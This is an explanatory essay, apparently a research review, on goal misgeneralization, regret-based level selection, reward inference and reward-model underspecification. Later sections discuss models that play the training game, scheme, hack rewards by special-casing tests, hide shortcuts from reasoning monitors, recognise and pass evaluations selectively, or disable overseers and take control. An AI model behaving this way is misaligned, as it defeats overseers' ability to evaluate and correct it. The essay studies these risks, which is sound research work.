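The adversary can choose only from the levels that the designer's simulator can produce. This guarantee holds even when levels that distinguish going to the cheese from going to the corner are rare. But if the simulator always puts the cheese in the corner, a policy of going to the corner has no regret on any level.

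The guarantee is also weaker when the agent cannot see everything that matters. Suppose two levels hide the cheese behind different doors, the doors look identical, and the mouse gets one guess. Every policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of these levels. A policy can then fail half the time in mazes with visible cheese without increasing the maximum regret the adversary can find, so the objective does not reward fixing those failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refinement by Beukman and colleagues that could address this problem.

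An adversary trained to minimise the agent's return is rewarded for choosing impossible levels. When the researchers tried this in mazes where walls can block off the cheese, about 80% of the levels the adversary selected were unsolvable, compared with 18% of the ordinary training levels. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels. Maximising regret instead avoids this problem, because regret is zero in any level where every policy scores zero.

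### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three kinds of maze modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. Each maze was a 13-by-13 grid with random walls. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

The baseline, domain randomization, trains the agent on levels sampled from a fixed distribution. The last column shows roughly what share of distinguishing levels domain randomization needed to avoid goal misgeneralization.

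| Environment | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, they went to the corner, took the dish or collected too many keys, so they were still competent but had learned the wrong goal.

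The share needed depends on how prominent the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, and the researchers had marked the dish's position on six of them but the cheese's on only one. When they marked the dish on only one grid too, domain randomization worked fairly well even with small shares. Similarly, in the two-cue model, recording a cue on a larger scale gave it more influence. This dependence on prominence is a reason not to treat 1%, 2% or 10% as a general rule.

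Longer training helped a little. Rare conflicting examples take many steps to have an effect, and in Cheese on a Dish a 0.1% share of them gradually became enough when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. For smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

### How regret-based selection works

No practical method can search all levels for the worst distribution. Existing methods, known as unsupervised environment design, approximate the adversary with a stored collection of difficult levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of them. Prioritized level replay (PLR) alternates between two steps:

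1. Sample new levels from the training distribution and run the current agent in them without updating it. Estimate its regret in each level and keep the levels with the highest regret in a store of 4,096.
2. Draw levels from the store, favouring those with high regret. Train the agent on them and update the regret estimates.

ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", adds a third step:

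3. Copy the levels just used for training and make twelve small random edits to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. Estimate the agent's regret in the edited levels and keep those where it is high.

Suppose the agent has learned to go to the corner. Its regret is then close to zero in levels where the cheese is in the corner, so these levels drop out of the store. A rare level with the cheese elsewhere has high regret, so it stays in the store and the agent trains on it repeatedly. ACCEL also fills the store with variations of that level.

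Estimating regret requires a value for the best attainable return. The practical estimate takes the highest return that any version of the agent has achieved in that level and subtracts the current agent's average. For comparison, the researchers also computed the exact maximum with a program that solves each maze, which is possible in a small maze but rarely in a realistic task.

### Where selection succeeded and failed

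In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method avoided goal misgeneralization when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. At the smallest share, the published settings imply that it would have sampled about 16 distinguishing levels out of 1.6 million in each of the two cheese environments.

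Selecting levels roughly doubled the computing time, because the agent also had to run in levels it did not train on. The extra computation is unlikely to explain the advantage of selection, though, since the longest domain randomization runs had more than seven times the usual amount of training and still performed worse.

Poor regret estimates can make selection worse than no selection. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so an agent seldom opens them quickly by chance. If the best attainable return is 3 and no version of the agent has earned more than 1, an agent that earns 1 has an estimated regret of 0 and a true regret of 2. The method then discards levels it should keep. PLR suffered less, apparently because ACCEL has more freedom to create levels, so bad estimates can skew its selection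 further.

Selection also fails when distinguishing levels almost never arise. PLR can only replay levels it has sampled, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. Neither method could therefore help when the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL avoided goal misgeneralization even with such a distribution, although someone still had to build a simulator that supported those edits.

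The researchers took one agent from each training setup and tested it in a single maze with the cheese in 122 positions. Some agents that did well on average reached the cheese in most positions but failed in a few. A worst-case guarantee should rule out such failures, so these agents had not reached the minimax optimum.

### Larger worlds and language models

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. Their improved estimate, combined with a level generator that receives more frequent feedback, consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially in larger environments. They aimed to produce agents that can solve unfamiliar levels, so their results are evidence about competence more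 than about goals.

Another approach, PAIRED, trains a second agent and uses its score in place of the best attainable return. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how this idea applies to training environments for language models, where designers look for tasks neither too easy nor too hard for the current model. Some systems have a language model write the code for new environments, and one, Eureka, has it write the reward code as well.

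In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), the model being trained helps redesign its own environment. After each stage of reinforcement learning, it receives a summary of its training behaviour and its failures on validation tasks, then proposes settings for the next stage. This resembles level selection, but it relies on failures that someone has already detected. If no validation task distinguishes a proxy goal from the intended one, a model pursuing the proxy can pass them all, and the summary will not show the problem.

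A language model may also bring associations from earlier training that the new environment never tests. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* placed a language model agent in grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent always fetched the key and succeeded. But it was systematically drawn towards goal-like objects that had no use in the task. The paper conjectures that the agent had learned from games that keys mean progress, and that the instructions in its prompt did not always override this association. Varied levels could correct such a habit only if some of them penalised the agent for going for a useless key.

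None of these studies repeats the dose experiments at scale, so there is little basis for estimating what share of a large language-model agent's training cases would need to distinguish the intended goal from other goals.

### Correct rewards in rare cases

The theorems and experiments both assume, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues state, that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. This assumption matters because when the cheese is in the corner, rewarding the agent for reaching the cheese or for reaching the corner gives it the same training. All the information about which goal the designer intended therefore comes from the rewards in the other levels. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a reward function could be right in 99% of levels and still teach the wrong goal.

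If people assign rewards by watching recordings and have come to think of reaching the corner as finishing the maze, they will reward the agent for reaching the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. Adding more varied levels would then train the agent more firmly to go to the corner. Regret-based selection would not help, because it calculates regret from the same rewards. An agent that goes to the corner would have no measured regret. One that goes to the cheese would have high regret in every level where the cheese is elsewhere, so selection would concentrate on those levels and train the agent to stop going to the cheese.

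Random errors do less damage but raise the dose required. If people pay for the corner instead of the cheese in a fraction $q$ of distinguishing levels, going to the corner loses only $1 - 2q$ on average in those levels. Average return then excludes the corner policy only if

$$\alpha > \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2q}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the share must be above 2% if rewards are accurate and above 10% if they are wrong 40% of the time. If the error rate $q$ is above one half, no share is large enough. Random errors also distort the practical regret estimate, because a single mistakenly high reward can permanently raise the highest return recorded for a level.

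A reward function is also more likely to be wrong in rare cases, because designers usually check it against situations they know. InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting may be an example, if the ratings of such answers were noisy.

Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant trained before the Covid-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's meetings with friends. Alice always met them in restaurants, so the assistant could learn either to book restaurants or to arrange whatever Alice prefers. To separate these goals in training, the designer would have to think of including a pandemic and know what Alice would want in one. Shah and colleagues consider anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety a core difficulty, because so many features of the world stay fixed during training.

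Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect minimax regret training to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary will be better at finding or constructing rare levels with high regret. It is plausible that the search will improve, but a better search doesn't correct the rewards in the levels it finds, and it could lead to levels with wrong rewards faster. The researchers suggest that future methods might treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels instead of trusting the reward there.

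### Inferring the reward from behaviour

One way to avoid writing a reward for every rare case is to infer it from the behaviour of someone who already has the intended goal. This is inverse reinforcement learning, and it has its own problem of underspecification. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Let $R$ list the reward for each state of the environment, let $P_a$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, and let $P_\pi$ be the same matrix under the observed policy. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

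$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the long-run value of each state under the policy. The inequality therefore means that taking a different action for one step never leads to states with higher value on average. Like the conditions on the flight-booking assistant's weights, these inequalities usually allow a region of possible rewards. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because it makes every policy optimal.

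Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much of this ambiguity an observer can remove by choosing the environments. Some always remains. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same behaviour in every environment because they differ only in their units and starting point, so confusing them doesn't affect predictions of behaviour. No experiment can rule out a constant reward either, because an agent indifferent to everything might behave in any way.

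The remaining ambiguity comes from having too few environments, and new ones can remove it. For example, suppose we scale the rewards so that the agent's best state has a reward of 1 and its worst has a reward of 0. We can then measure the reward $r$ of another state by offering the agent a choice between that state for certain and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. The agent will prefer the certain option when $r > p$. If it does so at $p = 0.5$, we try $p = 0.75$ next. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten choices determine $r$ to within about 0.001.

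Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can freely choose how actions lead from state to state needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. In practice, an observer usually has a limited set of environments. For that case, they give a greedy method that repeatedly picks the most informative one and performs nearly as well as the best strategy for a fixed number of experiments. If none of the available environments separates two rewards, both remain possible.

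Later work relaxes or extends this setting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, offer a way to resolve the ambiguity about rewards for agents with an incentive to keep their choices partly random. Such an agent picks a slightly better option only slightly more often, so its choices also reveal how strong its preferences are. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has the learner choose environments in which the same state can lead to different outcomes, which can be crucial for telling plausible rewards apart. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, aiming to generalize to new ones.

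Langosco and colleagues draw a parallel between these results and goal misgeneralization. In both, two goals remain possible because nobody has yet seen a situation that separates them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, information about the right goal comes from the designer's reward, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning it comes from a demonstrator. Amin and Singh assume that this demonstrator behaves optimally in every environment, including unfamiliar ones. Alice's assistant, for example, would need to watch Alice arrange meetings during a pandemic. If she misjudged the risk of infection and kept going to restaurants, the assistant could wrongly infer that she prefers restaurants to staying healthy.

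## Can varied tasks separate the intended goal from the goal of scoring well?

In the examples so far, the designer could separate the intended goal from the proxy by adding the right situation to training and rewarding it correctly. If the designer moves the cheese out of the corner, for example, an agent that goes to the corner is penalised. This remedy does not work when the proxy is getting a high score from whatever process gives the rewards. Researchers mostly discuss this goal in connection with large language models, which developers train on a wide range of tasks and score with automatic tests, human ratings or models of human ratings.

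The argument that variety cannot rule out this goal has three premises:

1. Some signal scores every training task, and training favours one policy over another only through these scores.
2. On every scored task, a policy that aims at the score earns at least as much as a policy that aims at what the designer intended.
3. Each narrower proxy, such as going to the corner, loses score on some task that the designer could add.

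If all three hold, more varied tasks can remove the narrower proxies one by one, but they can never favour the intended goal over the goal of scoring well. Let $S_x(\pi)$ be the expected score of policy $\pi$ on task $x$. Let $\pi_S$ be a policy that gets the highest attainable score on every task, and $\pi_V$ one that always does what the designer wants. For every distribution $P$ of tasks,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,[S_x(\pi_S) - S_x(\pi_V)] \ge 0$$

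because the difference is never negative on any task. So whenever $\pi_V$ belongs to $F^*$, $\pi_S$ does too. The reverse does not hold. Suppose $\pi_S$ earns 1 on every task, while $\pi_V$ earns 1 on most tasks but 0 on a fraction $m$ where the scoring is mistaken. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.02$, both policies are in $F^*$ when $m$ is 1%, and the training is underspecified. When $m$ is 3%, only $\pi_S$ remains, and the problem has become a structural conflict.

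A designer can add tasks on which the two goals call for different behaviour, but as long as training rewards the score, any such task will favour the goal of scoring well. For example, suppose a programming error in CoinRun also gives 10 points for touching a certain wall. Levels with that wall distinguish an agent that pursues coins from one that pursues points, but they reward the agent that pursues points.

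The argument concerns which policies fit the training scores. Which of those policies a pipeline returns also depends on inductive bias. So far, "aiming at the score" describes only behaviour, meaning that the policy chooses the actions that something wanting a high score would choose. Whether the system represents the score internally, or favours actions because of it, is a separate question about motive.

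### Truth and what the evaluator would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) develops a version of the argument for systems that answer questions. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search picks the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, yet produce a video that looks just as good. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. The designers therefore want to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

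People can provide reliable answers only for scenes they understand, and two very different reporters have the same training loss on these answers. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal account of the scene into human terms. The human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. After a theft that nobody could detect on camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. If people mislabel 5 training scenes in 1,000, the translator disagrees with 0.5% of the labels and the simulator with none.

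Christiano and colleagues then looked for data that would separate the two. One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and label what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, but one that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100, gets it right. Even that reporter would miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to people.

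AI assistants could also teach the operator and the labellers whatever they need to know. The rival reporter would then simulate people who have had this help. It would differ from the translator only if the predictor contains knowledge that the assistants cannot pass on with reasonable resources. Christiano and colleagues think this is plausible. For instance, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. They also considered having people adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the video. Such a model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people could not use it to label anything.

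These steps resemble adding red squares to the blocks, which excluded colour but left texture. Each step rules out one simulator but leaves a better-informed one. This is still progress, because the better-informed simulator gives wrong answers in fewer situations. The counterexamples also don't show how often training would produce a simulator, because Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case and reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible way for it to fail.

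### Models that understand their training

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) applies similar reasoning to a model that acts. A hypothetical company trains the model with human feedback on games, programming, business advice and many other tasks, until it can do scientific research on its own. Cotra expects such a model to understand how people score its work and where their judgement is weak. She says it is "playing the training game" if it knowingly disregards what they want whenever this raises its reward. In one of her examples, the Catholic Church trains a model in the 1400s, and the model works out that the Earth goes round the Sun. Evaluators who are sure this is false will reward the model more for agreeing with them than for telling the truth.

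More diverse training is one of the standard remedies that Cotra considers, along with more careful evaluators, written justifications, and artificial situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Cotra expects them to fix most everyday problems, but thinks that training would still reward the model for doing whatever scores best. The model would gain from learning how to influence the more careful evaluators, and from judging how likely a given temptation is to be artificial. Honesty could at best score as well as this strategy, and only if training contained no situation where the model could see that dishonesty would score higher.

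Cotra goes on to argue that an AI takeover would be the likely result. That conclusion depends on more assumptions, including that companies race to build the most powerful models they can and take only obvious precautions. The claim about scores doesn't depend on those two assumptions, but it does require a model that can recognise scoring errors, so the agents in the maze experiments are little help in testing it.

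### Several motives with the same score

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes how different motives could produce the same high-scoring behaviour. Its example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of automatic tests its program passes plus a rating from another model. One agent might want reward for its own sake. Another, which the essay calls a schemer, might have a long-term goal, such as making paperclips, and seek reward because a model that scores badly will never get the chance to pursue that goal. A third might have several narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the rating model, whose strengths happen to be balanced so that together they produce the best-scoring behaviour.

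A model that relies on a single narrow proxy may lose score on some tasks, but a model that has learned a collection of proxies may not. If ten thousand tasks use only three scoring methods, a model could score well on all of them with three habits, each triggered by the kind of task it suits. To make such a collection lose score, a designer would have to vary how tasks are scored as well as what they require.

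When a task uses an unfamiliar scoring method, habits learned on earlier tasks do badly, and an agent does better if it can work out what will score well and acts on that. According to the essay, reinforcement learning would then strengthen more general motives, including the desire for reward. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained offer a loose parallel, since they switched from memorising tasks to using a general method once there were enough tasks. If the parallel holds, more variety would make score-seeking more likely.

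*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up, explains why motives matter even when they produce identical behaviour in training. An agent that seeks long-term power may try to disable its overseers when it gets the chance, but an agent with a collection of habits suited to coding tasks is unlikely to carry out such an unfamiliar plan competently. The follow-up also acknowledges that the original model left out how an AI's own reflection could change its motives, which may matter more than anything the model included.

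### From fitting the scores to winning

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes the best-known objection, which is that score-seeking fits the training data but this does not mean training will produce it. The paper defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were about rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, its training still won't have strengthened any plan to press it. A robot that cares about tidying up even has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would gradually make it care about the button instead.

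Turner adds that the argument from selection is too broad, because it applies equally well to other goals. Suppose the agent gets reward only when it reaches a target, and the target is always the only red object. Training then selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but most people mainly pursue other goals.

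Turner also points out that the theorems guaranteeing that an agent finds the best policy require it to try everything. A real agent may never try the action that would reveal a scoring error. The mixture model of Barzdukas and colleagues, described earlier for two policies with the same reward, can show how much this matters. Let a score-seeking policy have weight $w_S$ and the intended policy weight $w_V$, with no others in the mixture, and let the score-seeking policy earn $\delta$ more on average. Then

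$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_S}{w_V} = 2\,w_S w_V\,\delta$$

This is positive, so the score-seeking policy eventually wins, but it may take a very long time. When $w_S$ is small, the policy takes roughly $1/(2\delta w_S)$ to reach half the mixture. A policy that starts with a weight of 1 in 10,000 needs about 90 times as long as one that starts at 1 in 100, and one that starts at zero never gains any weight. *The behavioral selection model* says that many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them.

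Turner therefore disputes the inference from the three premises, not the premises themselves. It is less clear how strong this objection is for language models, because Turner wrote mainly about agents that start from scratch and said that the effect of pretraining still needed analysis. Pretraining exposes a language model to text about rewards, graders and exam technique, so the model can already produce thoughts about the score, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen. Turner also grants that training on a wide range of tasks could favour such thoughts. If an agent has to solve mazes and write sonnets, thoughts about reward may help with both, while skill at mazes helps only with mazes.

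Favouring simpler models may not select the intended goal either, as Christiano and colleagues found when they compared their two reporters. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, so a penalty on complexity seems to favour the translator. But the dictionary may get longer as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, while the model of human reasoning does not, and beyond some point the simulator would be simpler. For example, if the predictor represented the vault as atoms, even "diamond" could be hard to translate.

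Christiano and colleagues thought a penalty on computing time more promising, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, but the penalty runs into a similar difficulty. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to favour reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a simulator that uses this state as a source of randomness to pick one of the scenarios a person would consider possible. These cases are constructed, so honesty might still be simpler for real networks, but they show that nobody can assume it is. Cotra considers that assumption a particularly risky bet where honesty also scores lower.

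There is better evidence that an earlier goal can survive later training. Brown and Young's agents kept the preferences from their first stage, and the language model that Baines and colleagues had trained on charter documents kept following the charter after ambiguous fine-tuning. If a developer instilled the intended goal early enough, it might survive later training on tasks that fit both goals. But a few conflicting examples were enough to overturn the charter training, and a small share of tasks that rewarded dishonesty might overturn early training in honesty just as easily.

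### Tasks with accurate scores

For some tasks, developers know that the score is right. A computer can check a formal proof, and the rules of chess determine who won. On such tasks, a policy that aims at the score has no advantage over one that aims at the intended goal. Because the two score equally well, training no longer selects against the intended goal, but it doesn't favor that goal either.

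Accurate checks can do more than this if the agent does not know where they are. The premise that a score-seeking policy never earns less assumes that it knows how each task is scored, and a real agent often has to guess. Suppose a coding task seems to have a loophole. Using it gains $G$ if nobody notices and costs $L$ if a hidden check catches it. An agent that thinks it will escape notice with probability $p$ gains on average when

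$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

With $G = 1$ and $L = 9$, the threshold is 0.9. If one in five such tasks has a hidden check and the agent cannot tell which, $p$ is 0.8 and using the loophole loses 1 point on average. An overconfident agent that uses it anyway scores lower than an agent with the intended goal, so the premise fails in this case.

A score-seeking agent that estimates $p$ correctly leaves every one of these loopholes alone, just as the intended policy would. Training also rewards the agent for getting better at telling checked tasks from unchecked ones, and it will use the loophole when it is sure that no check exists. Cotra similarly argues that punishing a model for a failed attempt to seize power could teach it never to try, or could teach it to wait until it is more likely to succeed.

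### Scores learned from human ratings

Many tasks have no exact check. To score a summary or a piece of advice, developers commonly train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. If $r(x,y)$ is its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1))}}$$

A reward model is a predictor, so a finite set of ratings can underspecify it like any other. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether this happens. D'Amour and Heller, who led the original study of underspecification, co-wrote the paper.

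The team pretrained a language model five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were nearly equally accurate on held-out ratings. At the largest size, for example, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the team used them to pick the best of 16 new answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave the top score to different answers more than half the time, both for summaries and for a helpful assistant's replies.

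Choosing the highest-scoring answer exaggerates such differences because it selects for errors as well as for quality. Suppose the quality of the answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the quality plus an independent error with the same spread. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then has an average score of about 2.5, of which half is quality and half is error. A second reward model with unrelated errors would give that answer about 1.25 on average, and one that shared half of the first model's error variance would give it about 1.9.

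Eisenstein and colleagues found that the answers one reward model scored highest received lower scores from models with the same pretraining seed, and lower scores still from models with different pretraining seeds. The gap between same-seed and different-seed models did not disappear in larger models. The reward models' scores also diverged more when the team used reinforcement learning to train a language model to score well on one of them, since this moved the language model's answers further from those that people had rated.

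One remedy is to combine several reward models. In the calculation above, averaging five models with unrelated errors raises the quality of the chosen answer from 1.25 to 1.6. If the models share half their error variance, quality rises only to 1.4, and adding more models cannot raise it above 1.45. Eisenstein and colleagues' results are consistent with a mixture of separate and shared errors. On Reddit summaries, they compared answers chosen by the largest reward models with answers from the language model before any selection.

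| Chosen by | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining seed | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

The judge was a bigger reward model trained on the same ratings, so it may have shared some of the errors. An evaluation using a separate language model that was not trained on the ratings also favored the combined models, but it showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning, meaning that answers got worse as training raised their scores.

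Some faults appeared in every reward model in a group. In the ratings data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers were lists. After reinforcement learning with the combined reward models, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Summaries rewarded for factual consistency with an article became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with few claims contains few errors. The reward models agreed about all of these changes, so agreement among them was not evidence that the score was right. Networks trained from different seeds had likewise failed together on passive sentences.

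These experiments support the argument's concern about scoring errors, but they don't support any claim about motive. Training made lists more common because they scored well, and this explanation doesn't require the language model to have known anything about the reward model. This is close to Turner's view that reward builds habits.

### Reward hacking in recent models

Newer models cheat in more elaborate ways, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that a model may do this because it wants reward, wants to look successful, has habits that worked in training, or is scheming. Even a model that mentions getting a high score in its reasoning may only mean doing the task well.

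A model that learns to cheat in training may cheat in some contexts and not others. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers described a model that had learned to cheat in training. According to *The behavioral selection model*, it hacked its reward in coding tasks but behaved as intended in conversation. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed this. The pattern fits a collection of drives, each tied to a context, better than it fits a single desire for reward. In the emergent misalignment caused by narrow data, by contrast, the bad behaviour spread to unrelated questions.

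Cheating may also become less visible when the score depends on what a model writes about it. Suppose a developer penalises both shortcuts and written reasoning that mentions them. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, so the penalty does not single out the behaviour the developer wants. If the model then mentioned shortcuts less often, the developer could not conclude that it took fewer of them. Nor could the developer conclude that it meant to hide any, because training would make such remarks rarer even in a model with no information that anyone was reading.

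### Tests that a model can recognise

If training scores cannot separate two goals, developers can still watch what a model does in situations that were not scored in training. *The behavioral selection model* mentions "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward should accept, even if it expects the developers to retrain it afterwards. A model that wants to be deployed should refuse in order to avoid detection, and a model with the intended goal should also refuse, so the test can expose the reward-seeking model but cannot distinguish the other two.

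Most tests have a further weakness, which is that a capable model may notice them. To see how this could weaken the evidence from a test, suppose that a model with the intended goal always passes. A score-seeking model always passes when it suspects a test, and otherwise passes a fifth of the time. If it never suspects anything, a pass is five times as likely from the model with the intended goal, which makes it good evidence. If it suspects a test, say, 96% of the time, it passes with probability

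$$0.96 + 0.04 \times 0.2 = 0.968$$

A pass is then only 1.03 times as likely from the model with the intended goal as from the model with the goal of scoring well. Even twenty independent passes would not quite double the odds in favour of the intended goal.

This calculation assumes the worst about how suspicion affects behaviour. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not have concluded that it is, and it might behave the same way if the thought never occurred to it. Frequent suspicion is therefore not evidence of a bad goal, but it does make good behaviour less informative, because the tests may not cover situations in which the model believes that nobody is checking.

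Retraining a model after it fails a test can make the problem worse. *The behavioral selection model* warns that repeated training against the same tests, or close relatives of them, may teach a model to behave well only in tests or to recognise them more often, and suggests that this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A test used this way is in effect another scored task, so the original argument applies to it too.

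Researchers can make tests more realistic, but Cotra notes that nobody can safely train or test a model in a situation where it really could take control from people. People who trust a model and people who fear it would both expect unintended behaviour to disappear from the tests as the model improves, so its disappearance would not settle their disagreement.

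## What can settle the choice besides more varied training?

More varied data can provide the information needed to choose between the predictors in $F^*$. A designer can also provide it by writing down a requirement, labeling a few cases from deployment, keeping an expert on call, or describing the goal in words.

### Requirements and constraints

D'Amour and colleagues argue that underspecification calls for extra criteria to choose among equally good predictors. They use contracts, which are explicit statements of expected behaviour that a stress test could prove false. For the kidney model, one contract might be that moving a patient's records to another time of day should not change the predicted risk. Because contracts depend on the application, they suggest that practitioners get better at building their own stress tests instead of settling on standard benchmarks.

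One way to use a contract is to train many predictors and reject those that break it. This works only if the requirements are listed and the pipeline sometimes returns a predictor that meets them. Results on different stress tests are often only weakly correlated, so a long list is hard to satisfy. If half of all runs meet each of ten independent requirements, only about one run in 1,024 meets them all. Sometimes no run is acceptable. For example, none of the hundred BERTs scored above 4% on passive sentences. Testing reveals that kind of failure, but if a requirement is missing from the list, a predictor that violates it can be accepted without anyone noticing.

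Another way is to build the requirement into training. D'Amour and colleagues did this by retraining the kidney model without timestamps. It scored 0.368 on held-out data, slightly above the best of the original networks (0.366), so the constraint did not reduce held-out performance. If some predictor in $F^*$ meets the requirement, imposing it lowers the best attainable performance by at most $\varepsilon$.

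But the information in a deleted input can remain in the other inputs. The researchers added an output to the retrained network, without letting it influence the rest, and it could identify which quarter of the day a record came from with 85% accuracy. The pattern of blood tests probably helped. Staff took about 333,000 samples of creatinine, the substance used to diagnose kidney injury, between midnight and 6 a.m., but only 68,000 between 6 p.m. and midnight. The evening samples came from sicker patients, with injury rates of 9.2% against 6.2%, although the rate among all patients hardly varied with the hour. The retrained network may therefore still have been using hospital routine, but it may not have been, since a network can contain information that its predictions don't depend on. One way to find out would be to remove the unneeded blood tests from the records, as in the original stress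 test.

Some teams avoid choosing and instead average the predictions of several networks. This works well on held-out data, where every member of $F^*$ is nearly right and averaging cancels some of their separate errors. After a shift, some members may be following the wrong rule. Suppose 30 of 50 networks sort blocks by colour and give a red square an output of +1, while the other 20 sort by shape and give it −1. The average is +0.2, so the group sorts by colour.

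D'Amour and colleagues averaged their fifty ResNet-50 networks and found improvements on both ordinary and stress tests. But the more the networks differed on a stress test, the more of them had to be averaged to beat the best single one. On pixelated images, even averaging all fifty was not enough. The researchers suggest averaging only predictors that already meet the requirements, but finding those predictors, or the best single one, still requires a stress test.

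### Training predictors to disagree

Selecting among reruns is useless if they all follow the same cue. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore train predictors to differ. Their method, DivDis, needs labelled training data, unlabelled inputs from deployment, and some information for making the final choice, usually a few deployment labels. It has four steps:

1. Build a network with a shared body and two or more output layers, called heads. Train every head to predict the training labels.
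2. At the same time, run the heads on the unlabelled inputs and add a penalty when one head's answers can be predicted from another's.
3. Add a smaller penalty if a head's overall mix of answers strays from the expected one. Otherwise a head could satisfy step 2 by giving every unlabelled input the same answer.
4. Rank the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads disagree, have a person label the top few, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

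The penalty in step 2 is the mutual information between the answers $a$ and $b$ of two heads:

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose the unlabelled data contain equal numbers of red circles, blue squares, red squares and blue circles. If both heads use colour, they always agree and $I$ is 1 bit. If one head reverses the other's answers, $I$ is still 1 bit, because both use the same cue. If one head uses colour and the other shape, each of the four combinations of answers is equally common and $I$ is zero. The penalty therefore favours a pair of heads that use different cues, and the label of a single red square is then enough to choose between the two heads.

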